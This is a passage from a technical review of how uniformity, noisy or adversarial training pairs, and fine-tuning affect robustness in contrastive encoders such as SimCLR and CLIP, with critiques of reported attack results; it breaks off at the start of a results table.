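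The number of false negatives does not predict how much damage they do, at least to clean accuracy. About one negative in ten is false in CIFAR-10, and about one in a thousand in ImageNet. Yet *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that SimCLR falls further behind contrastive training with labels on datasets with more classes. Removing the detected false negatives closed 51.7% of the gap on ImageNet. A few false negatives may do a lot of harm, or labels may be more useful when there are many classes.

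### Adding uniformity to supervised training

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* describes the opposite intervention, which adds a small term to the cross-entropy loss of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The term favoured an even spread in one run and a narrow one in another. In the table, the number in brackets is the uniformity loss on the same test images, so lower means more even. The squares are 4 by 4 pixels.

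| Test images | No added term | Term favouring an even spread | Term favouring a narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.18% (−1.98) | 94.21% (−2.69) | 94.56% (−1.12) |
| Darkened (γ = 5) | 72.85% (−1.64) | 74.47% (−2.03) | 71.50% (−0.77) |
| Pixels shuffled within squares | 37.85% (−0.98) | 42.22% (−1.11) | 36.15% (−0.41) |
| Squares rearranged | 39.70% (−0.90) | 44.34% (−1.30) | 37.88% (−0.46) |

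The network with the more even spread was the most accurate under all three corruptions, and the one with the narrow spread was the least accurate. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

The paper's explanation is based on how widely embeddings spread within each class. This spread grows as MoCo v2 trains and shrinks under supervised training, with or without a contrastive loss. The paper suggests that supervised training may compress the embeddings too much and so discard features that don't help to separate the classes in clean photographs. Such features could become useful once a corruption destroys the usual ones. Gupta and colleagues instead see the spread within classes as the cause of fragility.

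The paper gives only one result per setting, doesn't report how much results vary between runs, and claims only a correlation between uniformity and accuracy. Shuffling is also very different from faint noise. The reference images were almost certainly shuffled too, so high accuracy does not show that shuffled images lie near their clean versions.

### A linear model with a strong background

Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, prove that uniformity can be decisive when the two inputs of a positive pair differ greatly in their background. In their model, a positive pair has the form

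*x* = *Aw* + *Bh* + *e* and *x*⁺ = *Aw* + *Bh*′ + *e*′.

Both inputs share the signal *w*, but their backgrounds *h* and *h*′ are independent of each other. For example, *x* and *x*⁺ could show the same handwritten digit on two different patches of grass. The terms *e* and *e*′ are faint noise with a variance of 1 in each input value. All of these are Gaussian, and the signal and background lie in orthogonal directions.

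The encoder is linear, *f*(*x*) = *V*ᵀ*x*, and should pick out the signal. Let the rows of *X* be *n* inputs and the rows of *X*⁺ their partners. Two matrices summarise the data:

*S* = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n* and *S*⁺ = (*X*ᵀ*X*⁺ + *X*⁺ᵀ*X*)/(2*n*).

*S* measures how much the inputs vary in each direction, and *S*⁺ measures how much of this variation partners share. A method based on alignment alone, PCA+, chooses the directions with the most shared variation, which are the top eigenvectors of *S*⁺. PCA++ adds a uniformity constraint, *V*ᵀ*SV* = *I*, which makes the encoder's outputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. The solution consists of the vectors *v* with the largest λ in the generalised eigenvalue problem

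*S*⁺*v* = λ*Sv*.

Here λ is the shared variation along *v* divided by the total variation along *v*. PCA++ thus ranks directions by the proportion of variation that partners share, while PCA+ ranks them by the amount.

In one example, each input has two values, the first containing a signal with variance 10 and the second a background with variance 500. With unlimited data, the diagonal entries of *S* are 11 and 501 (including the faint noise), those of *S*⁺ are 10 and 0, and all other entries are zero. Both methods then select the signal, whereas ordinary principal component analysis, which uses only *S*, selects the background.

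With 500 pairs, chance similarities between the backgrounds of partners give the second entry of *S*⁺ a standard deviation of about 22. Suppose the entry happens to be 22. PCA+ then chooses the background because 22 is larger than 10, while PCA++ chooses the signal because 10/11 = 0.91 is larger than 22/501 = 0.04. PCA+ makes this mistake in roughly a third of such samples. With 50,000 pairs, the standard deviation falls to about 2.2, and PCA+ almost always chooses correctly.

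More data does not help PCA+ if the number of input values *d* grows just as fast, because each additional value brings more chance correlations. Wu and colleagues let *d* and *n* grow with a fixed ratio *c* = *d*/*n*. For one signal of variance *a* and one background of variance *b*, the squared cosine between the direction that PCA+ finds and the true signal is, in the limit, at most

2*a*/√(*bc*).

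This bound approaches zero as the background gets stronger. For PCA++, the squared sine of the angle between the estimated and true signal converges to

1 − (1 − *c*/*a*²)/(1 + *c*/*a*),

provided that both variances exceed √*c*. The background variance *b* does not appear. With *a* = 10 and *c* = 1, this squared error is 0.10 however strong the background is. For PCA+ with *b* = 50,000, it is at least 0.91.

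On their conference poster, Wu and colleagues conclude that a constraint of this kind is "theoretically necessary" under strong structured noise. That goes too far, because they prove only that one method without the constraint fails.

The constraint can also do harm, because dividing each direction by its own variation amplifies directions that are mostly noise. In simulations, PCA++ became erratic once *d* exceeded about *n*, unless it first discarded all but the strongest directions of *S*. Discarding too many is also a mistake. In the example with two input values, keeping just the strongest direction would leave only background.

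Wu and colleagues also tested the method on 5,000 pairs of images showing a 0 or a 1 over photographs of grass. Ordinary principal component analysis failed to separate the two digits, PCA+ separated them partly, and PCA++ separated them clearly.

The result applies to deep encoders only by analogy. "Uniformity" here means uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, which is weaker than an even spread over a hypersphere. The background also varies within the training pairs, so it acts as an augmentation, and the theorem does not cover noise absent from training.

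### What an even spread can cost

*SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) proves that the uniform distribution on a hypersphere is optimal in a worst-case analysis of two simple predictors, kernel regression and nearest neighbours, so an even spread may be the best preparation for unknown tasks. The analysis covers how well embeddings support prediction, but not how far noise moves them.

In a linear encoder, equalising the variances of the outputs can increase sensitivity to faint noise. Suppose an encoder keeps two useful features with variances of 50 and 10, and noise adds a variance of 1 to each. Without rescaling, the mean squared displacement is 2 and the mean squared distance between unrelated inputs is 2 × (50 + 10) = 120, so the relative displacement is about √(2/120) = 0.13. If the encoder rescales both features to a variance of 1, the mean squared displacement falls to 1/50 + 1/10 = 0.12 and the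 mean squared distance falls to 4, so the relative displacement rises to about √(0.12/4) = 0.17. It rises because the weaker feature, which is noisier relative to its variance, now counts as much as the stronger one. For a fixed set of features with equal noise in each, such rescaling never lowers the relative displacement. A constraint that protects PCA++ from a strong background can therefore make it more sensitive to faint noise.

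For nonlinear encoders, the number of dimensions in the data sets another limit. *Location Encoders* (2026) studies networks that turn a position on the Earth's surface into an embedding and learn by contrastive training against satellite images. Its theorem covers inputs on a sphere of *k* dimensions, embeddings on a hypersphere of more than *k* dimensions and any encoder with a finite Lipschitz constant:

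- The embeddings occupy a set of at most *k* dimensions.
- Their distribution has no overlap with the uniform distribution on the hypersphere.
- If the image encoder is perfectly aligned with the location encoder, the contrastive loss stays above its lowest possible value.

Positions on the Earth have two dimensions, while the hypersphere here has 255. The embeddings therefore form a surface that cannot fill the hypersphere, though it can fold to spread them through many directions. One location encoder had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions it used) of 8 when its image encoder was trained from scratch, and 89 when it learned to match a pretrained image encoder. The theorem doesn't rule out a nearly even spread, and it doesn't establish how far the loss stays above the minimum.

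But folding makes an encoder more sensitive. Suppose an encoder maps the numbers between 0 and 1 to a thread wound around a ball of radius 1. To pass within 0.1 of every point on the ball's surface, the thread must be at least about 63 long, because it covers a strip only 0.2 wide and the surface area is about 12.6. The encoder's Lipschitz constant must then also be at least about 63, and halving the gaps between the turns would double it. An input change of 0.01 can therefore move the embedding by about 0.6. An encoder that laid the same inputs along half a circle would need a constant of only about 3, but it would leave most of the ball empty.

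How much this matters for photographs depends on how many dimensions they actually vary in. If there are fewer than 127, the same conflict arises in SimCLR, because it can approach an even spread over its hypersphere only by folding the data, and tighter folds require a more sensitive encoder.

### Noise added to the embeddings

Noise during training can also change how embeddings spread. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *FANoise*, add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of images and texts just before computing the InfoNCE loss. Take an embedding *q* with partner *k*⁺, and let *k̄* be the average of all candidate embeddings, weighted by the probabilities that the loss assigns to them. If the noise has variance δ² in each entry and *k̄* is roughly γ times *q*, the average gradient with respect to *q* is approximately

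−(1/τ) [ *k*⁺ − (1 + δ²/(τγ)) *k̄* ].

Without noise, the factor in front of *k̄* is 1. Noise increases it because candidates whose noise happens to point towards *q* receive more weight, which shifts the average towards *q*. This strengthens the push away from *k̄*, as if the negatives had more weight. Li and colleagues conclude that *q* moves away from the average and towards its partner faster, which would improve both uniformity and alignment.

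The predicted effect is tiny at the noise strength they use. Their noise has a typical length of 0.1, spread over 1,536 entries in one of their models, so δ² is about 0.0000065 if every entry gets the same amount. With a temperature of 0.07 and γ = 0.5, the factor rises by about 0.02%. Their preferred version puts more noise into the strongest directions, so the true increase may be larger, but this mechanism probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

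In small-scale tests on a benchmark of 36 datasets, adding noise raised the average score from 46.99 to 49.49 at a strength of 0.1 and 49.55 at 0.5, but lowered it to 46.28 at a strength of 5. In a larger experiment, the preferred version raised the score from 60.06 to 61.08. All runs used the same random seed, and the test inputs were ordinary images and texts without added noise. Li and colleagues do not report alignment or uniformity losses, so the change in these two properties is predicted from the gradient rather than measured.

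Their analysis does show which features noise destroys first. They ranked the directions in the latent space from strongest to weakest. Noise of strength 0.3 drowned out the directions after about the 600th, and noise of strength 1 drowned out those after about the 180th. As in the two-feature example, weak directions are the most vulnerable to noise, and an even spread makes an encoder depend on them more.

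### Do the two positions conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different kinds of input change. Gupta and colleagues mainly study small perturbations aimed at a class boundary, while the PCA++ theorem covers large background changes that training already included, so both can be right about the same encoder.

The effect of uniformity also depends on whether the aim is to recognise a single input or its class. Finding the original of a noisy photograph requires all other photographs to be far away, including those of the same class, so spreading individual photographs evenly helps. A classifier needs only the other classes to be far away, and the same spread reduces its margins. Removing false negatives could therefore make classification more robust and the search for an exact original less robust.

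Variety within a class does not have to reduce margins. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, train a supervised network with a penalty that confines each class to its own block of entries in the embedding. Suppose that an embedding *h* of class *y* lies entirely within its block, and that each class's weight vector *w* lies within the block of that class. Then no displacement of *h* can change the prediction if it is shorter than

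the smallest value, over all other classes *k*, of (*w*_y·*h*) / ‖*w*_y − *w*_k‖.

This is because *w*_k·*h* is zero, so the displacement has to overcome the correct class's whole score, *w*_y·*h*. If that score is 1 and the weight vectors have length 1, the margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Embeddings can spread out within their block, at right angles to *w*_y, without changing the margin. Samanta and colleagues report higher accuracy under corruptions and attacks than with standard training. But their guarantee limits movement in the latent space, so it doesn't cover pixel changes unless the encoder's sensitivity is also known. The method also needs labels to assign the blocks, and SimCLR has none.

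One real conflict remains, over corrupted photographs. Gupta and colleagues also blame uniformity for SimCLR's large losses on ImageNet-C, but in the experiment with supervised networks, more uniformity went with smaller losses under shuffling and darkening. On ImageNet-C, the classifier learns from clean photographs, whereas in the other experiment the reference images were probably also corrupted. To settle the matter, researchers could retest the same three supervised networks with clean reference images, measuring both relative displacement and accuracy under faint noise, corruptions and attacks.

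## Does training on noisy or adversarial pairs make the latent space more robust?

If alignment makes an encoder robust only to the changes that separate its positive pairs, then adding a new kind of change to the pairs should make it robust to that change too. Experiments mostly support this prediction. Adding random noise to the pairs modestly improves performance on noisy inputs, and adding adversarial perturbations raises accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to about 40%. But SimCLR encoders also tolerate some noise that their pairs never contained, so the changes in the pairs don't fully explain the encoders' robustness.

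### Clean and noisy pairs

The simplest change is to use noise as an augmentation, so that a clean input and its noisy copy, or two copies with different amounts of noise, form a positive pair.

de Silva Edirimuni, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Joint Normal Estimation and Point Cloud Filtering*, used such pairs to clean up 3D point clouds. Each positive pair showed the same small patch of an object at two noise levels, with one copy rotated. They froze the trained encoder and added a second network that predicts which way the surface faces and how far to move a point to put it back on the surface. For comparison, they trained the same design on the task from scratch, with noisy patches but no pairs. Contrastive pre-training lowered the mean squared error in the surface's direction from 0.037 to 0.034 and the error in the points' positions by about 1%.

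They tested the explanation more directly in another experiment. They trained the prediction network on Gaussian noise only, tested it on simulated noise from a lidar (a laser scanner), and varied only the noise in the pre-training pairs.

| Noise in the pre-training pairs | Position error under lidar noise (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|
| No contrastive pre-training | 3.796 |
| Gaussian | 3.787 |
| Gaussian and lidar | 3.731 |

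Pairs with Gaussian noise lowered the error by 0.2%, and pairs that also contained lidar noise lowered it by 1.7%. This is the predicted order, but the differences are tiny, and the encoder trained with lidar noise also had more varied training data. Noise alone was also not enough. When de Silva Edirimuni and colleagues left out the rotations, the error in the surface's direction rose to 0.037, the same as without contrastive pre-training.

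Choi and colleagues report a larger effect and a better ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) with a four-legged robot. Their simulated depth images contain random errors of about a centimetre, missing readings at the edges of obstacles and stray specks in the distance. Unlike an ordinary controller, their controller, DAWN, is given these noisy images. It also has to reconstruct the clean image from the noisy one, and a contrastive loss pulls the representations of the two images together. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot crossed the hardest stairs, gaps and steps, calculated from the differences that Choi and colleagues report.

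| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 74.2% |
| Noisy images | 76.7% |
| Noisy images and contrastive loss | 81.3% |
| Noisy images and clean reconstruction | 82.4% |
| All three | 88.2% |

Seeing noise during training added 2.5 percentage points and the contrastive loss added another 4.6, so pairing the clean and noisy images seems to help more than exposure to noise alone. If each figure averages 900 attempts (three terrains, three training runs and 100 attempts each), the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 1.9 points from chance alone, so the 4.6-point gain is probably real. Choi and colleagues note that the two components together added more than the sum of their separate gains, but the excess is only 1.2 points and could easily be chance.

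DAWN also tolerated stronger noise than it was trained on. When Choi and colleagues doubled the size of the random errors and made missing readings more common, its success rate fell by 6.5 points, compared with 17.5 for the controller trained on clean images. They did not separate the effects of the contrastive loss and the reconstruction in that test, and the stronger noise was the same kind as in training. On a real robot outdoors, DAWN succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts at the hardest obstacles, compared with 16 for the controller trained on noisy images and 14 for the one trained on clean images. This order matches the simulation, but 30 attempts are too few to establish it.

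### RUSH

RUSH, the method of Pang and colleagues, combines noisy pairs with randomised smoothing, a technique that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It has three stages:

1. **Pre-training.** SimCLR trains a ResNet-18 as usual, except that one crop in each pair receives random noise. The noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 brightness steps.
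2. **Classifier training.** A linear classifier learns from labelled images with the same kind of noise. The encoder stays frozen apart from some offsets in its normalisation layers.
3. **Prediction.** RUSH adds fresh noise to the test image 64 times and returns the class that wins the most votes.

Pang and colleagues report 87.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 77.8% under PGD with a limit of 8/255. They attribute much of this to the "natural robustness" they expect from contrastive training, which they argue lowers the Lipschitz constant. Their ablation shows how much these results depend on the noise.

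| Pre-training | Noise in pre-training | Noise in classifier training and voting | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | No | No | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| SimCLR | No | Yes | 87.2% | 67.8% |
| SimCLR | Yes | Yes | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Supervised | No | No | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | No | Yes | 65.4% | 37.6% |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | 63.6% | 51.0% |

Plain SimCLR's accuracy fell to zero under attack, so RUSH's result does not show that contrastive training is robust by itself. Pang and colleagues point instead to the gap between SimCLR and supervised pre-training when both use noise. But adding noise and voting had already cut the supervised network's accuracy on clean images by 22 points, which suggests that it handles heavy random noise poorly. It was also a weak baseline, since the cross-entropy network that Gupta and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 95.4% on clean images,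 although that network was larger.

The ablation is more informative about random noise. When each unattacked image was classified from a single noisy copy instead of by a vote, accuracy was 86.4% if the SimCLR pairs had contained noise and 82.9% if they had not. Adding noise to the pairs therefore improved accuracy under noise, as the explanation predicts. But an encoder trained only on crops, mirror images and colour changes still kept most of its accuracy under noise strong enough to make a picture look very grainy, so something other than noisy pairs must account for that. The classifier was trained on noisy images, so the result does not establish that the noisy embeddings stayed close to the clean ones.

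### How far to trust the figure of 77.8%

RUSH's reported accuracy under attack is probably much too high, because the attacks probably failed to find the most harmful perturbations. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (79.5%) than under plain PGD (77.8%), although AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD. Running PGD for longer did not lower accuracy either, which was 77.5% after 20 steps, 78.0% after 40 and 78.3% after 80. When Pang and colleagues widened the noise to 0.7, accuracy under attack came within half a point of clean accuracy.

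Another of their tests confirms this. RUSH's accuracy was 62.3% on images that PGD had computed against a different defended network, ACL, and 79.9% on images computed against RUSH itself. The limit on pixel changes was 8/255 in both cases. RUSH's accuracy against the worst perturbation of that size is therefore at most about 62%, and a better attack could lower that bound further. Pang and colleagues write that every method did worst against attacks designed for it, but their results for RUSH contradict this.

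The likely cause is randomness. To attack RUSH, PGD has to estimate a gradient by averaging over noisy copies, and fresh noise makes each estimate unreliable. The standard version of AutoAttack has a similar weakness against random models, such as the diffusion-based classifier.

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee that does not depend on any attack, but not at these settings. The guarantee relies on overlap: if two images are close, most of the noisy copies of one could also have come from the other, so the votes must be similar. RUSH draws its noisy copies from a cube with sides of 0.6 in 3,072 dimensions. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255, or 0.031, shifts the cube by that amount in every dimension. The two cubes then share about 95% of their width in each dimension but only

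(1 − 0.031/0.6)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁷²

of their volume. The votes for the two images come from practically separate sets of noisy copies, and the argument places no limit on how different they can be.

### Attacked copies as positives

Adversarial training usually needs labels, because the attack looks for the change δ that most increases the classifier's error:

minimise over the weights: E[ max over δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*) ].

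Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, removed the need for labels by attacking the contrastive loss instead. Their method, RoCL, repeats three steps:

1. Make two crops of each photograph, as SimCLR does.
2. Use PGD to alter the first crop so that the contrastive loss rises. This moves its embedding away from that of the second crop and towards those of other photographs.
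3. Update the weights to pull the first crop, the second crop and the altered copy together and to push other photographs away.

The attack needs no class labels, because it only has to bring one photograph's embedding close to another's. Each new attack uses the latest weights, so training keeps producing pairs that exploit the encoder's remaining weaknesses.

ACL, from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, attacks both crops at once. Its loss is

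loss(*a*, *b*) + loss(*a* + δₐ, *b* + δ_b),

where *a* and *b* are the two crops and PGD chooses both perturbations to make the second term as large as possible. Clean and attacked images pass through the same network but use separate normalisation settings, because their internal statistics differ so much that sharing them harms accuracy on both. Jiang and colleagues also tried attacking only one crop, and training on attacked pairs without clean ones. The combined loss worked best.

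ACL never pairs a clean crop with its own attacked copy, yet it still limits displacement indirectly. If every permitted change to *a* leaves its embedding within a distance *r* of the embedding of *b*, then no such change can move it by more than 2*r*. (This ignores the separate normalisation.)

Gupta and colleagues re-measured both methods on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Clean | PGD, length 0.25 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
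|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, ordinary pairs | 92.7% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoCL | 86.0% | 70.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| ACL | 86.2% | 72.3% | 39.8% | 10.2% |

RoCL and ACL provide the best evidence that robustness depends on the pairs. Both methods keep SimCLR's basic loss, but training on attacked positives raises their accuracy under attack from zero to about 40%. They were trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but they also did far better against attacks that limit the perturbation's total length. Much of the benefit disappeared when the per-pixel limit was raised to 16/255. Dropping likely false negatives during training added 2.3 points to RoCL and 1.5 to ACL at 8/255.

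Training on random noise reduces an encoder's sensitivity much less than training on attacks does, because random noise rarely points in the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive. In the earlier example of an encoder with one highly sensitive direction, an attack moves the embedding 48 times as far as random noise of the same length. The alignment loss squares distances, so an attacked pair contributes about 2,300 times as much to it as a noisy pair does. This sensitivity is therefore one of the largest sources of error when training on attacked pairs, but it has almost no effect when training on noisy pairs.

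These results are accuracies, so they don't directly measure displacement, but the layer-by-layer comparison by Ghofrani and colleagues points the same way.

More recent claims of higher accuracy need the same scrutiny as RUSH. In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 images paired with copies altered by two different attacks, then trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. With a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of about 8/255, they report 68.67% accuracy under PGD but only 55.28% under single-step FGSM. An iterated attack should do at least as much harm as a single step, so their PGD was probably too weak. They also report 15.59% under PGD for the same network without their training, where other researchers found 0%. They did not use AutoAttack. With a ResNet-18, their method reached 31.27% under PGD.

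### What attacked pairs cost

RoCL and ACL lost between six and seven points of clean accuracy in tests by Gupta and colleagues. They also need much more computation. ACL runs five attack steps on every batch, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary SimCLR update, and then trains on four versions of each photograph instead of two. This adds up to roughly seven times the computation of SimCLR, sustained for 1,000 passes through the data. RUSH avoids most of this extra computation because adding random noise takes almost no time, although voting over 64 copies increases the computation needed for each prediction.

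Training on adversarial pairs doesn't necessarily improve robustness to every other kind of perturbation. Jiang and colleagues tested fine-tuned networks on 19 types of attack and distortion not used in training. On average, ACL was 2.42 points more accurate than Selfie, an earlier robust pre-training method that doesn't use contrastive pairs. But under Gaussian noise, which is random rather than chosen to cause errors, ACL was 0.23 points less accurate.

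### Does the robustness survive fine-tuning?

The answer depends on how the user fine-tunes the network. Jiang and colleagues adversarially trained the whole network on labelled images, starting from random weights or from weights pretrained with Selfie or ACL. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under PGD attack.

| Starting point | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
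|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90% | 49.36% | 49.12% | 23.07% |
| Selfie | 80.05% | 49.83% | 54.63% | 24.75% |
| ACL | 82.19% | 52.82% | 56.77% | 28.33% |

ACL improved every result, but a network that started from random weights reached 49.36% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so most of the final robustness on that dataset came from adversarial training with labels. With a larger network, ACL's advantage under attack shrank to 1.3 points.

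Starting from ACL makes a much bigger difference when labels are scarce. With labels for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, an earlier method that also used the unlabelled images reached 41.88% accuracy on clean images and 30.46% under attack. Starting from ACL raised these to 75.66% and 50.67%, and the second figure is close to the robust accuracy ACL achieved with all the labels.

This difference in fine-tuning probably also explains why published figures for ACL disagree. Pang and colleagues report 49.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost ten points more than Gupta and colleagues. Pang's group used a network released by ACL's developers. Its accuracy of 82.5% on clean images and 52.8% under PGD nearly matches that of the adversarially fine-tuned version in the table, so the 49.3% figure seems to include the benefit of robust training with labels.

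*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) introduced a successor to RoCL and ACL called AdvCL. It compared the three methods after either training only a linear classifier on clean images or adversarially training the whole network. AdvCL had the best accuracy in both settings, on clean images and under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues list its accuracy under AutoAttack as 49.7% on CIFAR-10, and as 34.7% when the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 but the classifier was trained on STL-10. Some robustness therefore carried over to STL-10, where clean accuracy was 63.5%.

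A third option, common in practice, is to fine-tune all the weights on clean labelled images. This does not penalise sensitivity to small perturbations, so it gives no reason to expect the encoder to stay robust. A frozen encoder keeps whatever stability it had, although a linear classifier on top can still give too much weight to the encoder's most sensitive features.

### Defending encoders that already exist

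Most users download an encoder and cannot repeat its pre-training with adversarial pairs. They can fine-tune it adversarially on their own task, but this tends to lower clean accuracy. Lei and colleagues cite Gen-AF, a 2024 method of this kind, which raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

Their own defence, ZePAD, is meant to avoid this loss by combining three encoders. Two are public encoders trained by different methods, such as SimCLR and BYOL, which the user fine-tunes on attacked images. The third learns only from the user's own clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD gives more weight to the more confident classifiers. The third encoder's classifier should be the most confident on clean images, and the other two on attacked ones.

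Lei and colleagues tested encoders from 11 pre-training methods against perturbations of up to 10/255, which the attacker computed without knowing the user's task. For encoders pre-trained and used on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 22.41% to 78.27%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. For encoders pre-trained on ImageNet and used to read house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 65.15% to 94.35%. Much of that gain probably came from the third encoder, which was trained directly on house numbers, while the baseline relied on ImageNet features.

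Users can also reuse the adversarially tuned encoders for other tasks. Encoders tuned on CIFAR-10 averaged 73.19% accuracy under attack on STL-10 and 59.47% on house numbers, compared with 52.03% and 13.11% without the defence.

These results are not comparable with the AutoAttack figures for RoCL and ACL, because the attacker knew how the public encoder had been trained and on what data, but did not target the complete system. Lei and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access, but the gains above come from the weaker attacker. Much of the protection against this attacker comes from using several encoders. In one ablation, accuracy under attack was 35.46% with the public encoder alone, 59.40% with all three encoders, and 74.71% when adversarial fine-tuning was added. The first 24 points of that gain did not require any encoder to become less sensitive, because a perturbation designed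 for one encoder often does not work on another.

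## How far does the robustness carry to other data, larger models and practical use?

CLIP, a widely used type of contrastive model trained on images and captions, works unusually well on new kinds of images, mostly because its training data are so varied. But attacks that change each pixel value by one or two brightness steps reduce its accuracy to almost zero, and larger versions are no more robust. In text encoders, an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning may move its embedding less than a harmless rewording does.

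### New kinds of picture

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. An image and its caption form a positive pair, and the other captions in the batch serve as negatives. For zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the most similar one.

Tests of CLIP often use natural distribution shift, meaning new pictures of familiar classes rather than altered copies of existing pictures. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet contains objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Like other tests of distribution shift, these measure accuracy, not displacement.

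A model that is more accurate on ImageNet is usually more accurate on other test sets. Researchers therefore calculate effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on another test set minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while the original CLIP models lost about 6. If the two groups had equal ImageNet accuracy, CLIP's effective robustness would be about 6 points.

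Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated where this advantage comes from in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained CLIP on the photographs and this text, and they trained an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same photographs and their class labels. CLIP roughly followed the usual ImageNet trend, so neither the captions nor the contrastive loss gave it much effective robustness. The best of these CLIP models reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, far below models in practical use.

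In another experiment, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues trained SimCLR on the pictures from a set of 15 million captioned images. They then fine-tuned it with class labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained with CLIP, even though its training used no language model. They conclude that the variety of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

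In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled this variety directly by training CLIP models on datasets of similar size but with different mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and other styles. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
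|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes in the test | 19.2% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other classes in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Variety raised accuracy by more than ten points even though the model had seen no sketches. Adding sketches of some classes then slightly lowered accuracy on the others, perhaps because the model learned that a sketch always shows a class it had seen sketched. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers did not lower accuracy in this way.

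Alignment may explain why variety helps. If a photograph and a painting of a dog have similar captions, training pulls both towards nearby text embeddings, and so towards each other. The differences in style then serve the same purpose as augmentations in SimCLR.

But aligning the final embeddings was not enough for the model to generalize to very rough doodles. When some captions named the style, the doodles' embeddings formed a separate group. Kempf and colleagues removed the style from the captions, and the doodles' embeddings moved closer to those of other pictures of the same things, but accuracy on classes with no doodles in the training data stayed close to zero (1.7% before the change and 0.7% after). The model still processed doodles differently in its earlier layers, so similar embeddings did not mean that it could apply what it had learned from photographs.

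The contrastive loss may still contribute to robustness. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP was consistently more robust than supervised classifiers in their tests, and suggest that the richer information in captions may explain this. *AspectCLIP* (2026) changes only the training objective, to allow for the many captions that can fit one image, and reports better accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier also rose, from 35.52% to 36.81%, so part of the gain may come from a better model overall rather than from effective robustness.

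Theory does not guarantee robustness to such shifts either. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) bounds the extra loss, but the bound grows in proportion to the size of the shift and the length of the embeddings. Embeddings on the unit hypersphere have a fixed length, so only the size of the shift can vary. That size is measured in the latent space, so the bound does not predict how far apart an encoder will place a photograph and a sketch.

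### Small attacks on CLIP

CLIP's robustness to new kinds of picture does not protect it from attacks. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of CLIP on ImageNet. Clean accuracy was between 76.4% and 77.8%, and attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 reduced it to 0.0% for all three. This vulnerability matters beyond classification because, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder.

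The usual defence is to fine-tune the image encoder on attacked pictures. One method, FARE, does this without labels by minimising

E[ max over δ of ‖*f*₀(*x*) − *f*(*x* + δ)‖² ],

where *f*₀ is the original encoder and *f* the new one. The attack looks for the change δ that moves the embedding furthest from its original position, and training moves it back. FARE therefore trains directly for small displacement in the worst case. Because clean embeddings should stay where they were, a system built on CLIP can adopt the new encoder without retraining its other parts. For the smallest of the three models, FARE raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 47.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 74.7%. The largest model reached only 41.8% under attack, although its training used smaller batches, which may explain the difference.

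This test used images similar to FARE's training data, which came from ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 14 other datasets, including pets, cars, textures and satellite images. It used a smaller CLIP model and attacks of up to 1/255.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
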